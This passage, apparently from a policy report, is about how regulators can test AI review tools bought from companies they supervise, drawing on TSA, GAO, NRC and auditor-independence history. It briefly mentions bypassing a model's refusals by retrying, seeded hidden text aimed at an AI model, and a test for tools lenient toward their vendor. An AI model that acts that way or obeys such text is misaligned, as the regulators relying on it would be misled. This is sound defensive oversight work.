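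**Restricted cyber functions** pose a different problem because an overseer may need to use them, not just test them. A financial regulator that wants to find weaknesses in banks' software before criminals do would benefit from the strongest hacking models, which developers also have the most reason to restrict. Mills mentions Project Glasswing, an example of controlled access to frontier models, as a sign that financial authorities and AI providers could work more closely together. Such an arrangement could give the regulator a strong tool, but the vendor would decide who qualified, for which uses and for how long. That would be awkward if the regulator later had to investigate the vendor.

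Open-weight models are a partial alternative. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. AISI found that safeguards did little to hinder its tests of open-weight models, and that it could get past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by retrying. A regulator could therefore use such a model for security testing without asking a vendor to lift its restrictions. The model's hacking skills would still be several months behind the best, so the regulator should seek controlled access to stronger models for the most serious threats and keep the open-weight model in case the vendor refuses or withdraws that access.

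## Exercises: red-team units that test the oversight body itself

An oversight body can measure how often its process fails only by testing it with known faults. A red-team unit is a small group, inside the body or beside it, that runs these tests. At the invented regulator, the unit would slip seeded cases (filings with a known fault) into the ordinary queue and record whether anyone caught them. It would also argue against decisions that reviewers had already made and check whether the AI tool is more lenient toward its own vendor than toward other companies.

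Seeding takes much less staff time than blind re-review. Staff would have to read about 1,000 filings to find 50 violations, whereas a red team can simply plant 50. But with seeding, the red team learns only about the kinds of fault it thought to plant.

### Invented patients and fake bombs

GAO runs a simple version of this test on government benefits by applying in the names of invented people. GAO's *Patient Protection And Affordable Care Act* (2025) describes applications for subsidised health insurance on the federal marketplace. The marketplace approved all four fictitious applicants for 2024. For 2025, GAO submitted 20. The Washington Times reported that the marketplace approved 19 and later cancelled one for lack of documents, leaving 18 with combined subsidies of more than $10,000 a month. In one 2024 case, the marketplace accepted an income estimate on the basis of documents that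 GAO had never sent.

GAO warns that these results can't be generalised to everyone enrolled, because a few invented applicants can't show how many real ones cheat. But the results do show that the checks GAO tested barely worked. Showing that a control works takes a much larger test than exposing a broken one.

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees screening at about 440 US airports, sends undercover staff through its own checkpoints with guns and simulated bombs. Results that emerged in 2015 reportedly showed that screeners failed 95% of such tests, according to Power Magazine's *Nuclear Power Plant Security Forces Fare Better on Inspections than TSA Agents*. *Testimony of Deputy Assistant* (2019), from the inspector general's office of TSA's parent department, reports that the office found vulnerabilities in all four covert tests it had run since 2014.

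GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) analysed about 15,600 tests of airport screening, some run by airport staff and some by testers from headquarters. At checkpoints, airport staff recorded higher detection rates in each of three six-month periods, by a margin larger than TSA's tolerance. The rates are classified. For checked bags, the two sets of results agreed within that tolerance, perhaps because those screeners never see who brought the bag.

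Screeners passed every airport-run test that GAO watched, but they failed many of those run by headquarters. GAO's staff saw some likely reasons for the gap. At one airport, the official in charge of testing routinely stood at the checkpoint during tests. At another, a screener said colleagues often recognised a test because officials hid the threat in the same bag every time.

TSA's Inspection office, which tests separately, has ways to prevent such leaks. It tells an airport's security director only moments before testing starts, tests several checkpoints at once and leaves after the first round. Its statisticians choose airports at random and decide before testing which results to discard, such as those from an officer who has already encountered the same test item. A regulator could copy nearly all of this. It could plant test filings with several randomly chosen teams on the same day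 and never reuse a filing.

### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, has staged mock attacks on power plants since 1991, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). US law requires these exercises at least every three years. NRC inspectors walk the site, run drills on a model of it, and plan an attack on the weaknesses they found, with advice from military special operations staff. A mock force with simulated weapons then tries to reach and "destroy" enough safety equipment to damage the reactor, while a separate guard force protects the plant from real threats.

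Defenders usually win these exercises. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* counts 33 exercises in 2025, at power plants and one fuel facility, of which 30 were effective, one was marginal and two were ineffective. In 2024, 34 of 38 were effective and the NRC could not determine the outcome of the other four, according to its *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program*. Between 2018 and 2025, eight exercises were ineffective, with never more than two in a year. But the guards know that an exercise is under way, so these figures measure how well they respond, not how alert they normally are.

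The NRC is now handing much of the testing to the plants. Its staff proposed in *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) that operators write the attack scenarios, within NRC limits and subject to NRC approval. The staff also proposed dropping the labels "effective" and "ineffective", and no longer treating a failed defence as a violation in itself. They argued that simulated fights are partly artificial and that the labels had encouraged a "win or lose" mindset and disputes over planning. Separately, they planned to evaluate an industry-written scoring method that would limit how difficult a scenario could be.

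The staff's own list of drawbacks included uneven scenarios, concerns about independence and a perception that plants were less accountable. The commissioners approved the changes in April 2026, in the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), and directed the NRC to switch to observing a single exercise run by the plant after the current three-year cycle. The NRC has stressed that it keeps the power to review and approve scenarios under the revised process.

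A focus on learning may well help guards improve. But airport test results looked better when airports ran the tests themselves, and the same could happen at nuclear plants whether or not security improves. Outsiders would also find it harder to tell whether security had improved because, according to the staff paper, the annual report to Congress would no longer contain formal outcomes.

### Arguing the opposite conclusion

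Seeded cases test whether reviewers find a fact, but a reviewer can find it and still wrongly decide that it doesn't matter. To test judgement, the red-team unit can take closed files and make the best case for the opposite decision.

The CIA set up a unit for this purpose, the Red Cell, shortly after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Its analysts write papers to challenge the agency's prevailing view or explore possibilities it has neglected. In one paper, which leaked in 2010, they considered what would happen if other countries came to see the United States as an exporter of terrorism. Papers like this can't produce a detection rate, so it is hard to say how much they improve the agency's work.

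Experiments suggest that dissenters should believe what they argue. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001) found that a sincere dissenter stimulated more and better thinking in a group than someone assigned to play devil's advocate, in any of the three versions of the role they tested. Assigned opposition still seems better than none. In experiments by David Schweiger and colleagues in the 1980s, groups with a devil's advocate made better recommendations than groups that sought consensus, although the consensus groups were happier with the process.

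The regulator could therefore start with doubts that staff actually hold. Two members of the unit would each read the closed files independently, before seeing the decisions, and anyone who reached a different conclusion would argue for it. Other staff could refer files they thought a colleague had closed too soon. The unit would assign a devil's advocate only when nobody disagreed with the decision.

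If the unit uses AI to help build counterarguments, the model should differ from the one under test. Ghanem and Al-Bander ask for at least one grade of separation on their substrate scale, which a different version of the same model can satisfy. Even models from different companies often share errors, so using a different vendor is the safer minimum.

### Why findings go unanswered

The health insurance marketplace had years to fix the weakness GAO exploited. GAO first identified the fraud risks in 2015, according to Axios' *Obamacare exchanges vulnerable to fraud* (2025). In 2016, GAO reported that federal and state marketplaces had approved its fictitious applicants, and that nearly all of them kept their coverage despite sending false documents or none. In 2017, it found that the responsible agency had not designed processes to verify eligibility. GAO cannot make an agency act on its findings.

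TSA was slow to fix vulnerabilities even when its own staff found them. In 2008, GAO found that TSA had no systematic process to ensure that managers considered its testers' recommendations or recorded their reasons for accepting or rejecting them. TSA created a process in 2015, and its Inspection office submitted nine vulnerabilities. By September 2018, TSA had closed one of them, two years after submission, because the relevant office had changed its policy. Three had waited four to seven months for anyone to take charge of them. TSA attributed the delays to changes in leadership and staff and to the complexity of some threats. The process had no fixed deadlines, so nobody had to explain a delay.

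Outside pressure helped. Members of Congress had asked GAO for the review, and GAO recommended that TSA set deadlines. By the time a U.S. House committee held a hearing on the unresolved warnings in 2019, TSA's rules included time frames for steps such as naming an owner for each vulnerability, according to GAO.

Even when an oversight body doesn't ignore its red team, the team can lose its independence without anyone acting dishonestly. Testers whose promotions depend on the managers they test have a reason to choose easy cases, and testers who stay for many years may come to share the managers' assumptions.

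### Setting up the unit

The unit should report to the regulator's board, not to the manager who bought or runs the AI tool. Because the regulator would still be testing itself, an outside body such as the national audit office should also plant its own cases each year, perhaps 50. If the regulator catches many more of the internal cases than the external ones, the internal tests are probably too easy or are being leaked. TSA uses a similar comparison, and since fiscal 2018 it has judged airport directors partly on the gap between local and headquarters results. That gives directors a reason to run local tests honestly, which a detection-rate target would not.

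The budget can be small, but the board should fix it for several years so that managers can't cut it after a bad result. Suppose the unit prepares 200 test filings a year at five hours each, argues against 100 closed decisions at four hours each, and spends 200 hours on the vendor test described below. That is 1,600 hours, or one staff-year. Tracing the causes of failures and writing reports might take another, so the unit would need about two of the regulator's 200 staff. Members should rotate back to ordinary work after two or three years.

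Only the unit and one board member should hold the list of planted filings. The unit also needs a final check before any letter is sent, or the regulator might open an investigation into a company that doesn't exist. If the AI tool runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor also receives the test filings, so they should look like the rest of the queue and arrive in small numbers throughout the year.

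Every finding should have a named owner within a month and a written answer within two. The owner may reject the finding but must give reasons. The unit should test a repair with new cases before the finding is closed, and the annual report should list how many findings remain open and for how long. The regulator can publish overall results without revealing how to evade its oversight. The NRC has reported its exercise outcomes while withholding details of serious weaknesses, whereas the TSA classifies its test results, so the public has to rely on leaks.

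### What a perfect score is worth

Suppose the unit plants 50 violations and the regulator catches all of them. A process that missed 6% of such violations would still catch all 50 about 4.5% of the time. By the same reasoning as for blind re-reviews, the highest miss rate that a perfect score leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is

$$1-0.05^{1/50}\approx 5.8\%.$$

If 500 of the year's 10,000 filings contain violations, up to about 30 could still go undetected. One miss among the 50 raises the upper limit on the miss rate to 9.1%.

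| Violations planted | Highest plausible miss rate if all are caught | Highest plausible miss rate if one is missed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 22% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

These limits apply only to violations that are as hard to find as the planted ones. If the unit plants obvious violations, the regulator will get a reassuring number that is a poor guide to how well it finds hidden ones. It would help to copy violations from past cases that the regulator missed for years, and to include tricks such as hidden text addressed to an AI model.

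The unit should record the AI tool's output separately from the reviewer's decision. Suppose the tool flags 42 of the 50 faults and reviewers find three of the other eight unaided. A combined score of 45 would not show that reviewers caught so few of the tool's misses. Finding the cause of a miss is harder. GAO watched TSA testers choose among three possible causes by ruling out two and settling on the third by default.

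A detection rate also means little without the false-alarm rate, and Ghanem and Al-Bander want auditors to report the two "together or not at all". Assume again that 100 of the 10,000 filings contain a serious fault, and suppose the tool flags 90 of them. If it also flags 10% of the 9,900 sound filings, staff get 990 false alarms, and only one flag in 12 is real. If it flags 2% of the sound filings, staff get 198 false alarms, and nearly one flag in three is real. Reviewers who dismiss 11 flags for every real one may start to dismiss the real ones too.

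Half of the unit's 200 test filings should therefore be sound. The unit should edit them the same way as the faulty ones, by changing a harmless sentence where the others contain a violation. If reviewers flag the sound filings unusually often, they may be recognising the editing, much as the screeners recognised the bag.

### The same filing under another name

A matched test can show whether the tool favours its vendor. The unit takes a filing with a known fault and makes two copies, identical except that one carries the vendor's name and the other a rival's. It replaces product names, addresses and anything else that would identify the original company. The unit gives the copies only to the software, because false filings about real companies in the reviewers' queue could harm those companies if one leaked.

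Suppose the unit does this with 200 faulty filings and gets the following results.

| Tool's response to the pair | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Flags both copies | 170 |
| Flags neither copy | 10 |
| Flags only the rival's copy | 16 |
| Flags only the vendor's copy | 4 |

The tool missed 26 faults under the vendor's name (13%) and 14 under the rival's (7%). The comparison depends on the 20 pairs with different results: the tool missed the fault only under the vendor's name in 16 and only under the rival's in 4. If the name made no difference, each of these pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.2% of the time. The regulator would have good reason to confront the vendor.

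Milder favouritism could escape notice. A split of 13 to 7 is a gap of three percentage points, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 26% of the time. Running more pairs would make such a gap easier to detect. At the earlier assumed price, reading a 100-page filing costs about 67 cents, so reading both copies in 2,000 pairs would cost under $2,700. Writing 2,000 faults by hand would cost far more, but the unit can avoid that by using ordinary filings and comparing the priority that the tool assigns to each copy.

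The unit should run some copies twice unchanged to learn how often the tool gives different results for the same input. It should also include an unknown company, because comparing the vendor only with a famous rival would not reveal a tool that is lenient towards every famous name.

An oversight tool may favor text written in the style of its vendor's model, and changing the company name in a filing won't reveal this. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a measurement in which GPT-4, used as a judge, preferred its own output. To test for this bias, the red-team unit can have the vendor's model and a rival's model each draft a filing from the same facts, check by hand that both drafts include the fault, and give both the same company name. If the tool misses more faults in text written by the vendor's model, companies that draft their filings with that model will be checked less strictly.

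## History and field trials: the rules that keep auditors independent

Planted filings and matched tests can show that a tool favours its vendor, but only after the tool is in use. For other kinds of checker, lawmakers have tried to prevent favouritism with rules on who appoints them, who pays them and where they may work next. Company auditing has the longest record of such rules. Companies listed in the United States must have outside accountants check their accounts, and each company pays the firm that checks it.

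### Enron and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, audited the energy company Enron until Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Enron had kept debts off its books through partnerships, some of them run by its own finance chief. Andersen had several reasons not to challenge this. In 2000 it earned more from Enron for consulting and other services than for the audit. Its staff had permanent offices in Enron's headquarters, and some former colleagues held senior finance jobs there. When Carl Bass, a partner who ruled on difficult accounting questions, objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the account.

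Congress responded in July 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which changed five things:

- Auditors may no longer sell certain services to the companies they audit, including bookkeeping, the design of financial computer systems and internal auditing.
- The partner who leads an audit must hand it over after five years.
- A firm may not audit a company if one of the company's top finance executives worked on that audit for the firm within the past year.
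- A committee of directors who do not otherwise work for the company, instead of its managers, appoints the auditor and sets the fee.
- A new nonprofit body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), registers audit firms, inspects their work and can fine or ban them. Listed companies pay for it through a compulsory fee.

The company still pays its own auditor, and it can keep the same firm for decades as long as the partners change. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) notes that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of making companies change firms too, but Congress did not require it.

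### Do the rules work?

Research on side fees is mixed. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found that companies that paid their auditors relatively more for side work were more likely to just meet analysts' profit forecasts, a sign that managers may have adjusted the figures. Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) compared companies that later had to correct their accounts with companies that did not, and found no consistent link between corrections and fees for systems design or internal auditing, two of the services that Congress banned. Companies that bought tax advice from their auditors corrected their accounts less often, perhaps because the tax work taught the auditors more about the business. Fees were not assigned at random in either study, so companies that buy a lot of consulting may differ in other ways.

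The case for changing firms is weaker still. Carcello and Nagy (2004) found that accounting fraud was more likely in an auditor's first three years with a client, when the auditor knows the business least. GAO studied mandatory firm rotation at Congress's request and concluded in 2003 that it might not be the most efficient way to strengthen independence. Changing only the partner looks better. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) found that Chinese auditors made more corrections to clients' accounts in a departing partner's last year and in the successor's first. The departing partner has a reason to correct errors because a colleague will soon read the file.

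The evidence for public inspection is stronger. Some governments refused to let PCAOB inspectors visit audit firms in their countries, so Lamoreaux (2016) could compare foreign auditors that were open to inspection with those that were not. The auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls.

### Credit ratings: the same conflict with fewer rules

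Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to grade the securities the banks sold. Kalkar and colleagues describe how a bank that could not get the top grade from one agency would go to another that would give it. Investors relied on the grades, and securities backed by risky mortgages collapsed in value when the housing market fell.

Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite show the pressure on credit rating agencies. Griffin and Tang found that, at one agency, the team monitoring existing ratings judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team that dealt with business. The gap between the teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by the companies it rates with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same company differed more when the agency paid by companies probably had more business at stake.

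In 2008 New York's attorney general got the credit rating agencies to require payment before they issued a rating. This stopped banks from making the fee depend on the rating, but they could still take their next deal to another agency.

### The Gujarat trial

Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed outside auditors' incentives, so they tested such a reform with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 the state's High Court had required highly polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired a certified auditor, who was supposed to visit in each of three seasons, measure pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and report to the regulator.

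The court had included safeguards similar to those for American accountants. An audit firm could serve a plant for at most three years in a row, each team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports. The system still worked badly. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480 at the time) for an audit, while proper sampling and analysis at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so it is very unlikely that auditors were taking all the measurements they reported.

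The trial covered all 473 plants in the regions around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat that had to get such an audit from a private firm. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules differed in four ways.

The research team assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not choose another. A central fund raised by the study paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees whatever the report contained. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks, measuring the same pollutants in the same places. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, as measured by these checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000,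 which kept the average at 45,000.

A 20% checking rate can deter more than it seems to. If an auditor invented readings at five plants and each had a separate 20% chance of a back-check, the chance that at least one would be checked would be $1-0.8^5$, or 67%.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers had the same colleges measure pollution at a sample of plants still under the old rules, without warning the plants' auditors. The auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found 59% over it.

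| Result | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings that fell just under the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' particle readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| All pollutants: how much more often auditors than colleges reported a reading within the limit | 29 points | 5 points |

The new rules removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and their readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

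Plants under the new rules also polluted less. In a survey about six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old rules. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the smaller fall in air pollution could have been chance. The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose because most of the cuts came from plants far over the limit, for which the regulator reserved its harshest penalties. A few very dirty plants under the old rules enlarged the estimate of the average fall, which dropped to 0.11 when the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings.

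The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, which suggests that it mattered, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They argue that the parts depend on one another, because a higher fee alone would leave room for bribes, and with back-checks alone, auditors would still want to be rehired by plants that prefer lenient audits.

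Under Gujarat's old rules, auditors had to leave a plant after three years and could be struck off, but they still invented data while the plants chose and paid them and nobody repeated their measurements. Such rules may help where a regulator enforces them, but Gujarat's experience suggests that a limit on years of service gives little protection by itself, since an auditor who loses one plant can use a reputation for leniency to win another.

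### The 2026 laws on AI auditors

American states are now writing rules for auditors of AI companies, and so far the audited company still pays the auditor. Illinois has gone furthest by requiring yearly audits. Its law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models above a set amount of computation, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The auditor must check whether the developer complies with the law, assess the developer's internal controls and explain every deviation. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send the report to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency.

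Illinois's frontier AI safety law gives auditors some legal support. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) mentions detailed requirements for auditors' competence and for screening out conflicts of interest. The law firm Wilson Sonsini adds that the developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. That is better access than many evaluators have had under voluntary agreements.

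The developer chooses the auditor and can choose a different one the next year. The state may charge developers fees, but these cover the state's administrative costs, not the auditors' work. On Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, such an auditor has no more principal independence than Enron's auditor had. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These amounts are at most 0.2% and 0.6% of a covered company's annual revenue.

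SB 813, one of two laws California passed in September 2026, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to write criteria by 2028 for designating independent verification organisations. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), these organisations may charge the companies they assess reasonable market rates, provided that neither the payment nor its size depends on the result. They must stay free of those companies' control and report changes in their funding each year. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, including for conflicts of interest.

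Hiring one of these organisations is voluntary, but it may help a developer in court, where an audit that follows the state's standards is relevant but not conclusive evidence if someone sues over harm. The developer also has an incentive to pick the assessor most likely to approve. The ban on fees that depend on results stops a developer from paying extra for approval, but it doesn't stop an assessor from being lenient to win repeat business, which was the main problem with credit ratings.

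The companion law, AB 1405, will make it illegal from 2029 to sell or conduct AI audits for compliance with state law without registering. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a registered auditor may not seek a job with a company while taking part in its audit, or audit a company if a financial, business or employment tie would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's independence. The public can report misconduct.

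Earlier versions of the bill barred auditors from working for an audited company for 12 months after the audit, and from auditing anyone who had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final digest has neither ban. Unless the agency's regulations prevent it, an auditor could apparently start job negotiations with a developer days after finishing its audit and join it the same month. The broad test for ties that impair independence may still cover some former employees. Enforcement will also need money. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) put the cost of an earlier version of the register at $5 million to $10 million a year.

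Several proposals would go further. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for auditors to disclose their financial relationships, for cooling-off periods in both directions, and for standard contract terms that keep companies from shopping for a friendly auditor. They also want a body modelled on the PCAOB that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Kalkar and colleagues would bar evaluators from selling advice on fixing the faults they find, on the same reasoning as the ban on side services. They would also exclude anyone who holds shares in the company or whose close family does.

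### Paying auditors from a common fund

The proposal closest to the Gujarat trial comes from Kalkar and colleagues. Developers would pay a compulsory fee into a fund, and an administrator independent of them would choose and pay the evaluator for each assessment. A separate body would decide which evaluators qualify. Evaluators would bid by submitting a test plan, and the administrator would compare prices only among technically adequate bids. A developer could object to an evaluator over a documented conflict or lack of qualifications but could not name a replacement. Part of the fund would pay for repeat tests, which neither the developer nor the original evaluator could veto.

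Arrangements of this kind already exist. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees that help fund the Food and Drug Administration's review of their products, but the agency makes the decision. The paper also describes a weaker model, Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals over the company's content decisions. Meta put an initial $130 million into a trust to fund the board and does not hold the members' contracts, but the board depends on Meta to top up the trust. A fund for AI evaluators would need fees that a company can't withhold after a bad report.

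Random assignment would also need enough evaluators. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms worked in the two regions in the first year, enough for the researchers to assign them at random. Kalkar and colleagues describe the pool of qualified AI evaluators as small and overlapping heavily with developers' staff and contractors. If a state approved only five, the limit in Connecticut's pilot, and two had recently worked for a developer, the administrator would have three to choose from, and the developer would know all of them well.

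Back-checks are harder to apply to AI evaluation. The colleges in Gujarat could measure the same chimney with the same method ten days later and expect a similar number. Two competent evaluators could test the same AI model for dangerous abilities and get different results because they wrote different tests, so a gap between them would not prove that either was lenient. Kalkar and colleagues propose paying evaluators for completing an agreed plan, with no bonus for finding more failures, and having the qualifying body review random assessments and follow up credible complaints. These checks would expose skipped work, as back-checks did in Gujarat, but would do less about an evaluator who carries out a weak test in full.

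### A regulator that buys from a company it checks

Enron paid its auditor, Andersen, but the hypothetical regulator pays its AI vendor and earns nothing from it, so it risks losing a working tool rather than a fee. Auditing rules about careers, appointments and favours carry over well to regulators that buy AI, because their staff can still be tempted, but rules that change how the checker earns its money mostly don't.

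| Rule | Version for the regulator | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on side services | The vendor supplies the tool but does not test it, advise on enforcement or provide free extras | Yes |
| Partner rotation | A new person takes over the vendor's contract every five years | Yes |
| Firm rotation | The regulator changes vendor every five years | Only if it can find a supplier it does not regulate |
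| Cooling-off | Staff who choose or manage the tool wait a year before joining the vendor, and the reverse | Yes, though it may put off recruits |
| Separate appointment | Board members outside enforcement choose the vendor | Yes |
| Public inspector | The national audit office tests the tool | Yes, if the office does not rely on the same model |
| Random assignment | Software sends each filing to a randomly chosen vendor's model, never to the filer's own | Partly; it needs at least two vendors |
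| Pooled payment | One public buyer pays for the tools of several regulators | Weakly |
| Back-checks | Staff re-read a random sample without AI | Yes |
| Accuracy pay | Part of the vendor's fee depends on the re-reads | Hardly |

Changing vendor would take little staff time. If each of the 200 staff needed a day to learn the new tool, training would take one staff-year every five years, and re-testing the tool on known filings would add less than another. Moving data and rebuilding connections to other software would probably cost more. The bigger obstacle is the lack of a neutral supplier. The ICO supervises both Microsoft and OpenAI, so replacing one with the other would not remove the conflict of interest. A vendor's first years could also be its weakest, as with new auditors, because the regulator would not yet know what the tool tends to miss.

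Random assignment has a related problem, because a rival might benefit if the regulator treated the vendor harshly. With only two vendors, each would know that the other's model read its filings. People are a better choice for reviewing this small group of filings.

Pooling regulators' money to buy AI tools may do harm. A central buyer would spare each regulator from negotiating prices with a company it supervises. But the regulator's staff would depend on the product just as much, and if every regulator received the same model, they could all miss the same fault. Pooling makes more sense for testing the tools. Regulators could pay into a fund that hires testers for all of them, so that no regulator chose the testers for a tool it had bought.

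Paying for accuracy fails with an AI vendor because the sums are too small. In Gujarat, the least accurate auditors earned a third less per audit than the most accurate, which mattered to a small firm. The regulator would pay roughly $6,700 a year for the model's reading. Withholding a third of that would cost the vendor around $2,200, which a company with billions in revenue would not notice.

The regulator has enough staff to back-check filings at the rate used in Gujarat. Re-reading 20% of them at three hours each would take 6,000 hours, the working time of just under four of its 200 staff. The checks would work differently, though, because the auditors in Gujarat knew about them and could change their behaviour to keep their pay and licences. An AI model has no licence to lose, so any deterrent has to act on the vendor's managers, who care about the contract or publicity. Gujarat's regulator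 could also strike off one auditor and still have dozens left, whereas a regulator with no second supplier could find the same fault in re-reads year after year and keep renewing the contract.

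## Legal texts: conflict-of-interest rules for buying AI

Most purchasing rules protect the government from biased contractors and protect bidders from unfair rivals. Few cover a public body that has come to depend on a company it oversees, so a regulator that keeps renewing a contract with such a company may not be breaking any purchasing rule.

### The US rules in force

US federal agencies buy under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). Its *Subpart 9.5* (2026) sets the rules on organisational conflicts of interest. These arise when a company's other work or interests could bias what it does for the government or give it an unfair advantage over other bidders. Before awarding a contract, the contracting officer, who signs for the agency, must look for significant conflicts and avoid, neutralise or mitigate them. If the officer can't, the agency can refuse the award, or its head or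 a senior delegate can waive the rules in writing.

Three types of conflict have emerged from case law on these rules, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul*:

- **Biased ground rules:** a contractor influences the requirements for a contract that it could then win. The invented regulator would have this problem if a vendor drafted its tender for filing-review software.
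- **Unequal access to information:** the government gives one bidder non-public information that helps it win a contract, such as a rival's prices.
- **Impaired objectivity:** a contractor's other interests may keep it from giving impartial advice. A model that reads its own maker's filings seems to fit here.

One example in the subpart resembles the regulator's situation. An agency that regulates an industry hires a contractor to help develop a system for evaluating licence applications and to process them. The agency should bar that contractor from consulting for any applicant during the contract and for a reasonable period afterwards. A vendor that files its own documents has a more direct interest than a consultant, so a careful officer would apply the same reasoning. But she would have to think of software as something that can have a conflict. She needs to document her judgement only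 when a substantive issue exists, so if the question never occurs to her, there will be no record that she missed it.

The three types also leave gaps. All of them concern the contractor's bias or advantage, so they don't cover the regulator's own reluctance to upset a supplier. Unequal access concerns information that helps a company win a government contract, so it wouldn't cover a vendor learning from the regulator's queries that it was under investigation.

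### A better definition with wide exemptions

Congress ordered agencies to define the three types of conflict in 2022, after an outcry over a consultancy that advised drug companies and the Food and Drug Administration at the same time, according to Haynes Boone's *Preventing the Fox from Guarding the Henhouse*. A proposed rule followed in January 2025 (Federal Register, *Federal Acquisition Regulation*, 2025). The FAR Council, which writes the regulation, then began to rewrite all of it. The council left the conflict proposal out of the new text and said it would return to the subject later. Schwabe's *Part 9—Contractor Qualifications* (2025), a marked-up copy of the rewritten part, still lists the old subpart. The old rules therefore remain, and case law still defines the three types.

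The proposal would help a regulator identify and avoid conflicts of interest. Its examples of impaired objectivity include a contractor that supports an agency's enforcement work while assisting the companies facing enforcement. Bidders would have to disclose conflicts, and contractors would have to report new ones. Officers could avoid a conflict by taking advice from more than one contractor, or by writing contracts that leave little to the contractor's judgement. A regulator can likewise leave little to a model's judgement by asking it which page of a filing reports an incident, instead of how serious the filing is.

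However, the proposal exempts contracts for commercial products and purchases at or below a threshold, generally $350,000. The invented regulator would pay its vendor about $6,700 a year for reading filings, well below that threshold. Subcontracts for commercial services are also exempt, whatever their size. If an agency buys an AI service through a reseller, the reseller holds the main contract, and the developer's part may well count as such a subcontract. The present subpart is not limited to any particular kind of purchase, so the proposed rule could cover fewer AI purchases than the present one.

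Under the proposal, an officer should not disqualify a company without "hard facts", and the possibility of bad faith is not enough. A regulator that merely suspects a company's model of favouring the company would therefore not have grounds to disqualify it. The red-team unit's matched test could supply the facts, so the unit should run it during the trial period, before the regulator signs the contract. Even then, the officer could accept the risk if she judged that the benefits outweighed it and that the agency could manage it.

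The agency that wants the tool is mainly responsible for enforcing these rules. A losing bidder can protest to GAO or to a court. A company whose filings the tool processes usually can't, because it wasn't competing for the contract.

### Guidance on buying AI

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates purchasing deals for the US government. Its *Buy SI* advises agencies to define their needs, test products with a small group, protect their data, control costs, and consult the officials responsible for technology, AI, data, security and privacy. It does not mention checking whether the agency regulates the seller, and its list of officials includes no lawyer or ethics officer. The White House budget office's memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, does address vendor dependence, for example by requiring terms that protect government data and make it easier to switch vendors.

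New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation promises advice on "protecting independence" at the start of its guide, but the section on vendors treats this mostly as avoiding lock-in. It recommends that contracts include audit rights, exit plans, access to outputs produced with the regulator's data, and knowledge transfer when the relationship ends. If a vendor can't explain its system's outputs well enough, the product may be unsuitable for decisions about people's rights.

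The vendor section doesn't cover buying from a company the regulator oversees. It suggests looking first at AI tools already available through shared government platforms, which saves money and effort but could lead several regulators to the same supplier. Because the document is guidance, a regulator that ignored it would be accountable to its own leaders, or to an auditor who decided to check.

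### AI for a dollar

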